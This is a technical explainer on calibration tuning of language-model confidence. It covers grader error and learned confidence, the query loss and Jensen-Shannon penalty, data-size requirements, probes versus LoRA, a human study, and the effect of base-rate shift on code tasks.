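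Newer graders agree much better with people. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compares Gemini-2.5-Flash with two annotators on 400 short answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader's kappa was 0.97 with one annotator and 0.93 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.95. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini matched human labels for 90.9% to 94.8% of mathematics answers, depending on the dataset.

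In the Gemini comparison, the annotators and the grader both worked from the reference answers, so both can reject the same correct answer if a reference list is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators look up the facts instead. By that standard, a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grader that saw only the references accepted about 2.7% of the wrong answers and rejected about 19.8% of the right ones. Feng and colleagues stratified their sample by the dataset's original labels, so the rates could differ on an ordinary set of answers.

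### How grading errors change the learned confidence

Log loss teaches a model the share of similar answers that the grader passed, whether or not the grader was right. Suppose that a group of similar answers has true accuracy a, and that the grader passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The share it passes overall, which is the confidence the model learns, is then

s · a + f · (1 − a)

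Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an equivalent formula to correct published accuracy figures. They illustrate it with a lenient grader that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The formula gives these learned confidences for that grader and for the stricter one that Feng and colleagues measured:

| True accuracy of the group | Learned from the lenient grader | Learned from the strict grader |
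|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The lenient grader limits all confidence to between 0.3 and 0.9. Answers that are usually wrong get too much confidence, and answers that are right more than 75% of the time get too little. The strict grader makes nearly all confidence too low.

The groups keep the same order in both columns. As long as the grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones, a group with higher true accuracy gets higher confidence. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for labels flipped at fixed rates, and showed that any ranking with the best AUROC on the flipped labels also has the best AUROC on the true ones. Learning that ranking takes more data when more labels are wrong, but even with enough data, errors of this kind still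 harm calibration, though they no longer harm discrimination.

An experiment with deliberately corrupted labels gives an idea of the size of the effect. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a small model that chooses among named options and gives each a probability. With clean labels, its mean confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. When they replaced 10% of the training labels at random, accuracy barely changed (86.9% to 86.7%), but mean confidence fell to 4.6 points below accuracy. With 40% replaced, accuracy fell to 78.1% and mean confidence was 24.3 points below that. Khan and Misri ran each corrupted setting only once. They also fitted the model's temperatures on labels from the same corrupted file, so they can't tell how much of the shift came from the training itself.

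Real graders' error rates vary. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of common grading methods depend on answer length. If a grader marks long answers wrong too often, a model trained on its labels could learn to give long answers low confidence, and then the ranking would suffer too.

Testing with the same grader would not expose this. In the NeurIPS paper, GPT-3.5 supplied both the training and test labels for open-ended questions, so the ECE on those questions measures how well confidence matches GPT-3.5's marks. Feng and colleagues found that such a test can even make the worse of two sets of confidence scores look better. They used exact-match labels to fit corrections to two models' stated confidence and to choose among those corrections. On 141 held-out answers, where exact match marked 42% of the correct answers wrong,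 the chosen corrections beat the original confidence by 0.239 in Brier score under those labels. Under human labels, they were worse than the original by 0.103, and on a second set of questions by only 0.017, which could be chance.

There is a fairly cheap repair. People grade a small sample of the same answers, which gives estimates of s and f, and the formula can then be solved for the true accuracy:

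a = (share passed − f) / (s − f)

For the lenient grader, 0.42 converts back to (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.20. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of predictions with similar confidence. It requires only the average error rate in each group, which is much easier to estimate than which particular labels are wrong. The method suits the temperature scaling set well because group accuracy is what matters there.

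### The query and its loss

Once an answer has a label, Kapoor and colleagues append the query "Is the proposed answer correct?" to the question and answer, followed by two options, "(i)" for no and "(ii)" for yes. "A bank run" was labeled incorrect, so its training target is the token "i".

The loss compares only the logits of these two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If z(i) and z(ii) are the two logits, the confidence is

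q = exp(z(ii)) / (exp(z(i)) + exp(z(ii)))

and the training loss is log loss on q.

Suppose the untrained model gives "ii" a probability of 0.60 and "i" a probability of 0.20, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens that don't answer the query. Then q is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, and the loss for "A bank run", a wrong answer, is −ln(1 − 0.75) = 1.39. The update lowers z(ii) relative to z(i), so q will be a little lower for similar answers. If the loss were computed over the full vocabulary, it would be −ln 0.20 = 1.61, and part of the training would move the stray 0.20 onto the two options, regardless of whether the answer is right.

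The loss covers only the reply to the query. The proposed answer, such as "A bank run", is part of the input, so training doesn't teach the model to write it.

### The penalty on changes to the answers

Training on the query changes weights that the model also uses to write answers. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to keep it close to the original model, so they added a penalty for changing the probabilities of answer tokens. Let p be the original model's distribution over the next token, r the fine-tuned model's, and m the average of the two. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

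JSD(p, r) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(r‖m)

where KL(p‖m), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p ln(p/m) over all tokens. They computed it only at the tokens of the reference answer. The total loss is the log loss plus κ times the penalty, with κ = 1.

Suppose the original model gives "run" a probability of 0.8 and "jog" 0.2, and fine-tuning moves both to 0.5. The average distribution m gives them 0.65 and 0.35, the two KL terms are 0.054 and 0.047, and the penalty is 0.051. The penalty is 0 when the distributions are identical and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so even for a large change it is no larger than the log loss on one answer at 50% confidence.

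The Jensen-Shannon divergence performed better than either direction of plain KL divergence, the more usual choice. KL(p‖r) grows without limit as the fine-tuned model r comes close to ruling out a token to which the original model p gave high probability, so it forces r to cover everything that p covers. KL(r‖p) lets r drop some of p's options as long as it stays within the others. Kapoor and colleagues saw no obvious reason to prefer one of these behaviors for language models, so they chose by performance.

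Averaged over six models (LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each), the penalty reduced the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. It hardly changed the AUROC, which rose from 70.2% to 71.6%.

It is a little odd that a penalty on the answer tokens improves the reply to the query so much. The penalty probably works by limiting how far the fine-tuned model can move from the original in general. Without it, training may push confidence too close to 0 and 1. That would spoil calibration but leave the ranking mostly intact, which matches the results. Guo and colleagues had seen the same kind of overfitting in image classifiers. There is ample opportunity for overfitting here, since 10,000 updates on 32 examples each amount to 16 passes over a set of 20,000.

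### Training settings and temperature scaling

Kapoor and colleagues mostly kept default values and did not tune the method heavily.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Original weights | Frozen, stored in 8 bits each |
| LoRA rank (r) | 8 |
| LoRA scaling (α) | 32, which multiplies the added matrices by α/r = 4 |
| LoRA dropout | 0.1 |
| Optimizer | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, with a linear warm-up over 1,000 updates and cosine decay |
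| Batch size | 32 |
| Updates | 10,000 |
| Penalty weight (κ) | 1 |

A run took about four GPU-days on Nvidia V100 cards in the workshop paper, and one to three GPU-days with four RTX 8000 cards in the NeurIPS paper. The same LoRA settings work with a small classifier in place of the written query. The next section compares the two approaches.

After training, a single temperature for the confidence is fitted on the 2,000 reserved examples. These come from the same 16 datasets, so the temperature suits questions of that kind but may be wrong for others. The workshop paper reports this problem with a different signal, the probabilities that a LLaMA-2 7B model gave to its multiple-choice answers. On MMLU, these had an ECE of 22.7%. Fitting a temperature on the training datasets raised it to 31.0%, while fitting one on MMLU's own training questions lowered it to 12.5%.

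### Graded answers from data the model has not trained on

The graded answers should come from questions the answering model did not see in training, because a model does better on questions it has already seen. If it gets 90% of those right but only 50% of similar new ones, fine-tuning on labels from the questions it trained on will make it 90% confident in its answers to both.

Kapoor and colleagues tested this in the workshop paper. LLaMA-2 7B as released got 31.4% of MMLU questions right, so they first trained it to answer questions, using some of the datasets, which raised its accuracy to 49.3%. Then they calibration tuned it, either on the remaining datasets or on data like that of the first stage. The ECE on MMLU was 12.1% with different data and 13.2% with similar data. The yes-or-no judgments were right 64.0% and 64.2% of the time, respectively.

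The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from one model. Kapoor and colleagues call it marginal. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* provides some support, though Wang, Shi and colleagues studied fine-tuning in general rather than training on graded answers. They found that fine-tuning a model on material it already knew made it overconfident, while new material improved its calibration.

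Reserving data leaves less for teaching the model to answer, which Kapoor and colleagues note can slightly reduce accuracy. Most users avoid this trade-off because they start from a model that someone else has already trained to follow instructions. However, it is difficult for them to find out what the model was trained on, and they can't rule out overlap without a list. Questions written after the model's release are the safest choice.

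### Separate weights for answering and judging

The penalty does not completely prevent fine-tuning from changing the model's answers. When Kapoor and colleagues let the calibration-tuned LLaMA-2 7B write the answers as well as judge them, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 49.3% to 47.0%, and its ECE rose from 12.1% to 13.6%. The graded training answers came from the original model, so the fine-tuned model was judging answers slightly different from those it had learned on.

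They therefore used the original weights for answering and the fine-tuned weights only for judging. In the example, the original model writes "A bank run". The program then switches on the LoRA matrices, feeds in the question, the answer and the query, and reads off q. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so memory needs to hold only one copy of them plus the small LoRA matrices.

The arrangement still has drawbacks. The added matrices change the model's activations, so the judging pass must process the question and answer again from the start instead of reusing the computation from answering. The confidence estimate is also produced separately from the reply, so a model that answers with its original weights can't state its calibrated confidence partway through a reply or use it while generating the rest.

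Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that both answers questions and judges its answers, but the labels make this hard. If both tasks share weights, every update meant to improve the confidence can also change the answers. The model might no longer give an answer that was graded as wrong at the start of training, so the answers would have to be generated and graded again as training went on.

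## How many graded answers are needed, and which parts of the model to train

Calibration tuning requires choosing how much of the model to train and how many answers to grade. Kapoor and colleagues tested both choices on MMLU with their six LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. They used the usual multiple-choice form and an open-ended form, where the model sees no options and writes its own answer.

### Three trained methods and four baselines

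A probe takes the least compute to train. Here it is a small neural network whose input is the last layer's activations for the question and the proposed answer. LoRA with a classifier trains this network together with LoRA matrices inside the model. LoRA with a query omits the network and trains the model's reply to the correctness query, as in the standard procedure.

Kapoor and colleagues compared these methods with the same query without training, with a confidence the model wrote as a number, and with agreement among ten sampled answers. On multiple choice, they also used the model's probability for the option it picked. They applied temperature scaling before computing ECE, so the baselines also used some graded answers.

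In the sampling baseline, another language model decided which of the ten samples meant the same as the answer being judged. The confidence was the matching samples' share of the ten samples' total length-adjusted probability.

The probe alone beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones, where good results required both LoRA and the query. Among the baselines, written confidence numbers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the weaker trained methods did, but they were poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Sampling could be well calibrated but was very poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

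*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models without chat training are remarkably well calibrated when confidence comes from sampled answers grouped by meaning, which supports the sampling result on calibration. The poor discrimination may partly reflect the small number of samples. If a model would agree with its answer 70% of the time in the long run, the share among ten samples has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which makes ranking answers by confidence less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues also chose the sampling settings arbitrarily, because searching for good ones would have taken too much compute.

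Kapoor and colleagues' workshop paper gives exact figures for a linear probe on one model, a LLaMA-2 7B trained to follow instructions, tested on multiple-choice MMLU.

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 29.9% |
| Probability of the chosen option | 22.8% |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 20.3% |
| Query, untrained | 15.3% |
| Query, calibration tuned | 12.1% |

Contextual calibration adjusts the option probabilities so that they would be equal if the question were replaced by empty text such as "N/A". The linear probe did worse than the untrained query, whereas the neural-network probe in the later paper beat the baselines.

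The untrained query looks better in this table than it was. Its yes-or-no judgments were right 53.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for always answering "no", because the model got 49.3% of the questions right. Calibration tuning raised the accuracy of these judgments to 64.0%, a much larger improvement than the drop in ECE suggests.

Even the best method discriminates only moderately, with an average AUROC of 71.6% across the six models.

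### Why a probe falls short on open-ended answers

A multiple-choice prompt includes the candidate answers, and the model compares them as it picks one. The probability of the chosen option reflects this comparison. Kapoor and colleagues found that this probability predicted correctness well, and better in more accurate models. The activations probably keep enough of the comparison for a small network to predict correctness from them.

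With an open-ended question, the model has no list of answers to compare. It writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability it assigns to the wording is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. At the end of the answer, the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, and ordinary training does little to make it encode a judgment of the answer just written. LoRA can change earlier layers so that they compute such a judgment. The query may help because it turns the task into a kind of question the model can already answer.

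Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings from two unrelated models, which represent only the text. On open-ended MMLU, these classifiers did about as well as the probe. This suggests that the probe detected little about the model's own state. Much of its signal could have been the difficulty of the question, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on trivia.

The open-ended test may also favor trained methods for a less interesting reason. One example question in the workshop prompt asks which of the following is an accurate statement about arthropods. Without the options, many statements would be accurate, but the grader accepts only a match with the reference answer. Trained methods can learn that the grader usually rejects answers to such questions, which untrained methods cannot do.

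Later work supports using probes on multiple choice. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) compared a probe on the activations of every layer with the probability of the chosen option, for nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It measured the average error rate among the answers a user keeps, taken over all possible confidence cutoffs. On MMLU, the probe had a lower average error rate for all nine models, with improvements ranging from 1% for DeepSeek-67B to 41% for Llama-3.2-3B.

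The weakness on open-ended answers may also depend on the probe's input. Kapoor and colleagues gave their probe only the last layer's activations. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes a richer input for a probe on a frozen model. The method pushes the activations behind each token in the direction that makes that token less likely, measures how easily the model's choice changes, and trains a classifier on these measurements.

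### From 200 to 20,000 graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues tested the effect of training set size using LLaMA-2 7B Chat, LLaMA-2 13B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct on open-ended MMLU. The training sets ranged from 200 to about 20,000 graded answers.

Kapoor and colleagues found that around 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler baselines. More data kept improving both ECE and AUROC, with smaller gains after about 5,000. They also describe 1,000 examples as almost as valuable as 20,000, which is consistent with the continued improvement if the later gains are steady but small. The plot has a narrow scale, with AUROC marked only at 0.6 and 0.7.

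It is a little surprising that the small runs worked at all. If they kept the standard number of updates, training passed over a set of 1,000 examples 320 times and a set of 200 examples 1,600 times. That much repetition encourages a model to memorize the labels. The penalty on changes to the answers may have prevented the worst of the memorization, but Kapoor and colleagues report the penalty's effect only as an average over six models, not by data size.

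The plot also doesn't show how much results vary from one set of 1,000 graded answers to another, which matters to someone with the budget for only one set. Its shaded bands show variation across MMLU subjects.

### Do a thousand graded answers suffice?

The only baselines in the data-size plot are the untrained query and ten-sample agreement. The plot therefore does not establish that 1,000 examples are enough to beat written confidence numbers, which were relatively good at discrimination. Kapoor and colleagues also recorded a confidence of 50% whenever they couldn't extract a number from a reply, which would worsen the results for models that often don't follow the requested format.

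The number of labels needed may also be higher than 1,000. The standard recipe sets aside 2,000 graded answers for temperature scaling. Hugging Face's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-ct-oe*, the download page for one of the tuned models, lists the temperature as a separate file. Kapoor and colleagues don't specify whether the small runs also used those 2,000 answers. If they did, the 1,000-example run needed 3,000 labels and the 200-example run needed 2,200. The extra labels would affect ECE but not AUROC.

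Much simpler training may be enough if the labels come from the task where the model will be used. In the workshop paper, fitting a temperature on MMLU's own training questions gave almost as low an ECE on multiple-choice MMLU as calibration tuning on other datasets. Calibration tuning is therefore best justified when the user has no labels from the target task or needs better discrimination.

The baselines have also improved since 2024. Kapoor and colleagues found that prompted confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better in stronger models. Even their best prompted model, in a group that included LLaMA-3, did far worse than their worst fine-tuned one. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison between written confidence numbers and a probe on newer models. The table gives the Brier scores.

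| Task and method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: written number | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Trivia: probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| GSM8K: written number | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| GSM8K: probe | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.029 |

The probe more than halved the Brier score on trivia for the two smaller models. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the probe helped only a little on trivia and did worse than the written number on the GSM8K math problems. These scores seem to measure confidence against how often the model gets each question right over many attempts, so they aren't comparable with Brier scores for single answers.

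A small test of calibration tuning itself on a newer model was also discouraging. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, an undated post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, reports that preliminary results for Microsoft's Phi-4, after training on about 20,000 examples from datasets other than the test set, were "not substantially better than baselines". The result is too preliminary to count for much, but it is a reason not to assume that the advantage measured on LLaMA-2 carries over to newer models.

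Later work better supports the order of magnitude. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains a model to write its confidence as a number, performed best with 2,000 examples, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) used 2,000 per dataset.

### What a given number of labels can establish

Simple sampling error explains part of the data-size curve. If a model is right with probability p, its measured accuracy on n graded answers has a standard error of

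√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, where the standard error is largest, 100 labels give a standard error of 5 percentage points and a 95% margin of about 10 points. The table also shows the margin for a single confidence group when the labels are divided equally among ten. The last column is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show if its answers were spread evenly over ten groups, with confidences from 5% to 95%.

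| Graded answers | Margin for overall accuracy | Margin within one of ten groups | ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±31 points | 10% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±9.8 points | 3% |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±4.4 points | 1.4% |
| 20,000 | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points | 0.7% |

A thousand labels measure a model's average accuracy to within about 3 points, which is enough to correct general overconfidence, but the accuracy of each confidence group remains uncertain by almost 10 points. Five thousand labels cut both margins by more than half. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 halves them again, but the 15,000 extra labels narrow the margin on average accuracy by less than a point.

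These margins apply only to the mix of questions that supplied the labels. If the model's accuracy on MMLU is different, more labels from the same mix won't show it. The margins also don't directly limit discrimination, the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because the model can learn a cue from one group of questions and use it on another. An AUROC gain with 1,000 examples must come from such cues, not from a general correction to the model's confidence.

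The last column matters when testing a tuned model. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of 10% on 100 answers, so a test that small can't show that a model is miscalibrated by a few points.

### What people did with the confidence scores

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use better confidence scores. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and assigned about 20 to each version of the study. Each person answered 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions. In the main versions, participants saw Mistral 7B Instruct's answer to each question along with a confidence score. The researchers had first tried answers from GPT-3.5, but participants overwhelmingly accepted them.

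The scores came from the untrained query, from LoRA with the query, or from a random number generator. People generally ignored the random scores. The untrained query's scores mostly fell between about 30% and 50% and didn't help people much. The scores from LoRA with the query ran from about 40% to 70%, and people accepted answers more often when these scores were higher.

People therefore responded to the tuned scores, but average accuracy was about the same in all three versions. The scores helped the lowest-performing participants most. The biggest difference was between people who had a model's answers and people who had none. Each version had 1,200 answers, from 20 people answering 60 questions each, so a difference of less than about 4 percentage points between two versions could easily be chance. The true margin is wider because answers from the same person are correlated. Participants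 also learned after each question whether they were right, so they could judge the model's reliability without any scores.

Their comments suggest one way that people could respond to the model's confidence without becoming more accurate. One became very skeptical of the model below 50%, another automatically accepted its answers above 45%, and a third was comfortable above 40%. MMLU questions have four options, so a person with no idea of the answer has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. That person would lose accuracy by rejecting an answer with a calibrated confidence of 40%.

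The study doesn't show whether calibration itself affected people's behavior, because the tuned scores also had a different range and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Testing this would require showing two groups the same answers with the same confidence ranking, but giving one group calibrated scores and the other shifted scores.

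## Where calibration tuning carried over and where it did not

Every MMLU result so far already tests carry-over, because Kapoor and colleagues kept MMLU out of the 16 training datasets. But the test is fairly easy, since MMLU consists of exam questions with one correct option, like ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQ, which were in the training data. In the NeurIPS paper, Kapoor and colleagues therefore also looked at subjects that the training data barely covered, a change of answer format, questions with no known answer, and programming problems.

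### New subjects, new formats and unanswerable questions

Kapoor and colleagues sorted the training questions into MMLU's four categories (STEM, humanities, social sciences and other) using a linear classifier on OpenAI's text embeddings, trained on ten questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects. They estimated that STEM and humanities questions made up much larger shares of the training data than of MMLU, and that almost none of the training data came from social sciences such as economics, government and sociology. The tuned models' confidence was still about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on the rest.

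The estimate of the training mix is rough because the classifier had to put every question into one of the four categories, even HellaSwag and PIQA questions about everyday situations, which don't resemble any exam subject. Social science was missing only from the graded answers, since the models' pretraining text surely included plenty of economics and politics. The MMLU questions also have the same style in every subject. The result shows that the graded answers don't have to cover every subject, at least when the form of the question stays the same.

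Changing the answer format had more effect. Kapoor and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice answers and tested them on open-ended ones, and the other way round. Going from multiple choice to open-ended answers was harder, and a probe did not carry over effectively in that direction. LoRA with a query carried over well enough to beat a probe trained on open-ended answers. Overall, LoRA with a query performed almost as well after a change of format as without one.

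The asymmetry may arise because a model trained on multiple choice learns to rely partly on comparing the listed options, which open-ended questions lack. A model trained on open-ended answers has to judge each answer on its own, and it can still do that when options are listed. The grading also changes with the format, so a model trained only on multiple choice has had no chance to learn which answers GPT-3.5 tends to reject. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

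Kapoor and colleagues tested the tuned models on SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models were calibrated on the answerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, they gave lower confidence than the untrained query did, which would help a program decide when not to answer.

The tuned models gave unanswerable questions lower confidence than the untrained query did, but this is only weak evidence that they recognized those questions as unanswerable. If the untrained query was overconfident on everything, tuning would have lowered confidence on all questions, including these. An AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions would show whether the models could tell them apart, but Kapoor and colleagues reported only the distributions of confidence.

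### Code

None of the 16 training datasets involves programming, so code was the largest shift that Kapoor and colleagues tried. They took 62 problems, all rated easy on the practice site LeetCode, from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest questions. Three models wrote Python solutions, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test case. Both the untrained and the tuned query used a temperature fitted on the original mix of questions, not on code.

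| Model | Query | Problems solved | ECE | AUROC | Solved + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Untrained | 3.2% | 41.0% | 56.9% | 44.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Tuned | 3.2% | 46.4% | 80.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Untrained | 27.4% | 70.2% | 66.2% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Tuned | 27.4% | 21.4% | 85.1% | 48.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Untrained | 21.0% | 52.7% | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Tuned | 21.0% | 56.1% | 70.2% | 77.1% |

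Tuning raised the AUROC of all three models by 19 to 23 points. ECE improved only for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the other two.

The test had only 62 problems. LLaMA-2 7B solved two of them, so its AUROC would have been 50 points lower if its confidence in one of those solutions had been the lowest of all instead of the highest. By a standard approximation, its AUROC of 80.0% has a standard error of about 19 points. Mistral 7B solved 17 problems and Mistral 7B Instruct solved 13, which gives standard errors of 6 to 9 points. None of the three gains is conclusive alone, but together they make it fairly likely that tuning improved discrimination on code.

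The last column helps explain the ECE figures. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it can be at most accuracy plus ECE. It reaches that maximum when confidence is too high in every group of answers. The tuned LLaMA-2 7B got only two answers right, which limits how much underconfidence could have contributed to its ECE, so its mean confidence must have been between 43% and 50%.

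If the other means are also close to these limits, Mistral 7B improved so much mostly because it was so poorly calibrated before tuning. Its untrained query gave an average confidence of nearly 98% to solutions that failed almost three-quarters of the time. After tuning, its mean confidence was about 49%, nearly the same as LLaMA-2 7B's. The tuned LLaMA still had an ECE 25 points higher because its solve rate was 24 points lower.

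### How a change in base rate spoils calibration

A mean confidence near 50% would be reasonable on questions that a model gets right half the time. Suppose a model always states either 60% or 40%, gets half of its training questions right, and is perfectly calibrated on them. It is then given a task where it gets only one answer in 31 (3.2%) right. If nothing else changes, it still states 60% confidence for six in ten of its right answers and four in ten of its wrong ones.

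| Stated confidence | Training task: right | Training task: wrong | New task: right | New task: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 40 | 1,800 |

On the new task, 60 of the 1,260 answers with 60% confidence are right, or 4.8%. At 40% confidence, 40 of 1,840 are right, or 2.2%. The ECE rises from 0 to 45%, close to the tuned LLaMA-2 7B's 46.4%. The AUROC is 0.60 on both tasks, because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

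The general correction follows from Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Let s be the stated confidence and b the base rate. Then

P(right | s) / P(wrong | s) = [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] × [b / (1 − b)]

If the first bracket is the same on both tasks, only the second one changes when the base rate goes from b to b′. The corrected odds are therefore

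corrected odds = stated odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

A stated 60% means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A base rate of 50% means odds of 1, and two solved problems out of 62 mean odds of 2/60 = 0.033. The corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.033 = 0.05, which is a probability of 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%.

Applying the formula to each model's accuracy on code shows why LLaMA-2 7B's confidence needed to fall the most. The table is based on the assumption that confidence was calibrated at a base rate of 50%.

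| Stated confidence | Corrected for LLaMA-2 7B (3.2% solved) | Corrected for Mistral 7B Instruct (21.0% solved) | Corrected for Mistral 7B (27.4% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 28% | 36% |
| 80% | 12% | 51% | 60% |
| 90% | 23% | 70% | 77% |

Even 90% confidence in a LLaMA-2 7B solution should mean that it is probably wrong.

Statisticians call this kind of change label shift. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of a program that diagnoses a disease from symptoms and is then used in a place where the disease is rarer. Sick people have the same symptoms as before, but a given set of symptoms is now less likely to mean the disease. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates that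 even the best possible classifier needs a correction when the classes become more or less common.

The formula assumes that confidence in right answers has the same distribution on both tasks, and that confidence in wrong answers does too. This can only be approximately true for a move from exam questions to code. If it were exactly true, each model's AUROC on code would equal its AUROC on the training tasks, and there is no reason to expect that, because judging a program takes different knowledge from judging a fact.

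Mistral 7B Instruct probably does not fit the assumption that only the base rate fell. If it did, mean confidence should have fallen slightly or stayed level on code, because right answers get higher confidence on average and there were fewer of them. The tuned model's mean confidence on code was as high as 77%, so its mean on the training data would have been at least that high. To be calibrated there, it would have needed to get at least 77% of the questions right, which is unlikely for a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix that includes MathQA and Adversarial NLI. More likely, wrong programs got higher confidence than wrong exam answers had. A lower base rate can therefore explain all of LLaMA-2 7B's miscalibration but only part of Mistral 7B Instruct's.

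### Repairing calibration with a few graded answers

Correcting for a new base rate shifts every logit by the same amount. If the base rate falls from 50% to 3.2%, each logit drops by 3.4. A user who has some graded answers from the new task can fit this shift directly by minimizing log loss. The fit makes mean confidence equal accuracy on those answers, even if something other than the base rate caused the gap between them, as seems to be the case for Mistral 7B Instruct. Refitting the temperature would not work nearly as well, because it can't move a confidence of 60% below 50%.

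Very few labels are enough to remove most of the error. With two right answers out of 62, the 95% interval for the true base rate is wide in relative terms, from about 0.4% to 11%. A stated 60% would then become a value between 0.6% and 16%, all of which are much closer to the truth than 60%.

Subtracting the same constant from every logit does not improve discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change. Raising the AUROC requires information that distinguishes one answer from another, such as which kinds of programming error the model tends to make. A model can't learn much about what right answers have in common from only two of them.

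A larger experiment with real data shows the same thing. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers and tested its confidence on TriviaQA. They trained a second copy on graded TriviaQA answers for comparison.

| Training data | ECE on TriviaQA | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| MMLU, then recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.031 | 0.896 |
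| TriviaQA | 0.023 | 0.895 |

The MMLU-trained model ranked trivia answers as well as the model trained on trivia, but its confidence values were off. Correcting them with five percent of the dataset, roughly 700 graded answers, removed most of the difference in ECE between the two models. Xiao and colleagues fitted a flexible curve instead of a single constant, which needs more labels but can also correct errors that differ between high and low confidence.

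Calibration fitted on one dataset can fail on another. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that temperature scaling failed when moved between question sets on which the model had different accuracy, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) predicted whether a security filter had made the right decision, holding out each of 13 datasets in turn. Its best predictor had an average AUROC of 0.78 but an ECE of 0.21.

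An algorithm described by Alexandari and colleagues can also estimate the new base rate without any labels, by finding the base rate under which the observed confidence values are most likely. In the example with two confidence values, 40.6% of the answers on the new task have 60% confidence, and the only base rate that fits is 3.2%. However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption. If wrong answers on the new task got 60% confidence 45% of the time instead of 40%, the estimated base rate would be 27%. Grading a few dozen answers is a much safer way to estimate the base rate.

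Good calibration is attainable for code. Xiao and colleagues also trained on graded answers from Spider, a benchmark that asks for SQL database queries. For the queries of Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the ECE to 0.031, from 0.339 with a yes-or-no question and no training. But the AUROC rose only from 0.810 to 0.838, so here too labels from the task mainly improved calibration.

### Topic difficulty or the answer itself

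A tuned model could reach a respectable AUROC either by judging whether the answer fits the question or by learning which kinds of question the answering model usually gets wrong. Kapoor and colleagues compare the second way to judging a friend who speaks many languages imperfectly. Someone who knows how often she makes mistakes in each language only has to recognize which one she is speaking. This second way would not carry over to a topic whose error rate the tuned model had not learned.

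To tell the two apart, Kapoor and colleagues trained a model on mismatched data. They kept the questions and the original right or wrong labels, but replaced the model's answers with incorrect options. For example, if the model had correctly answered "run" to the question about moving quickly on foot, the training example might show "walk" with the label "correct". From this data, a model can learn only which questions tend to come with which label, not what a right answer looks like.

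The experiment was repeated with three instruction-tuned models. The models trained on swapped answers did surprisingly well, about as well as a probe, but much worse than models trained on the original answers.

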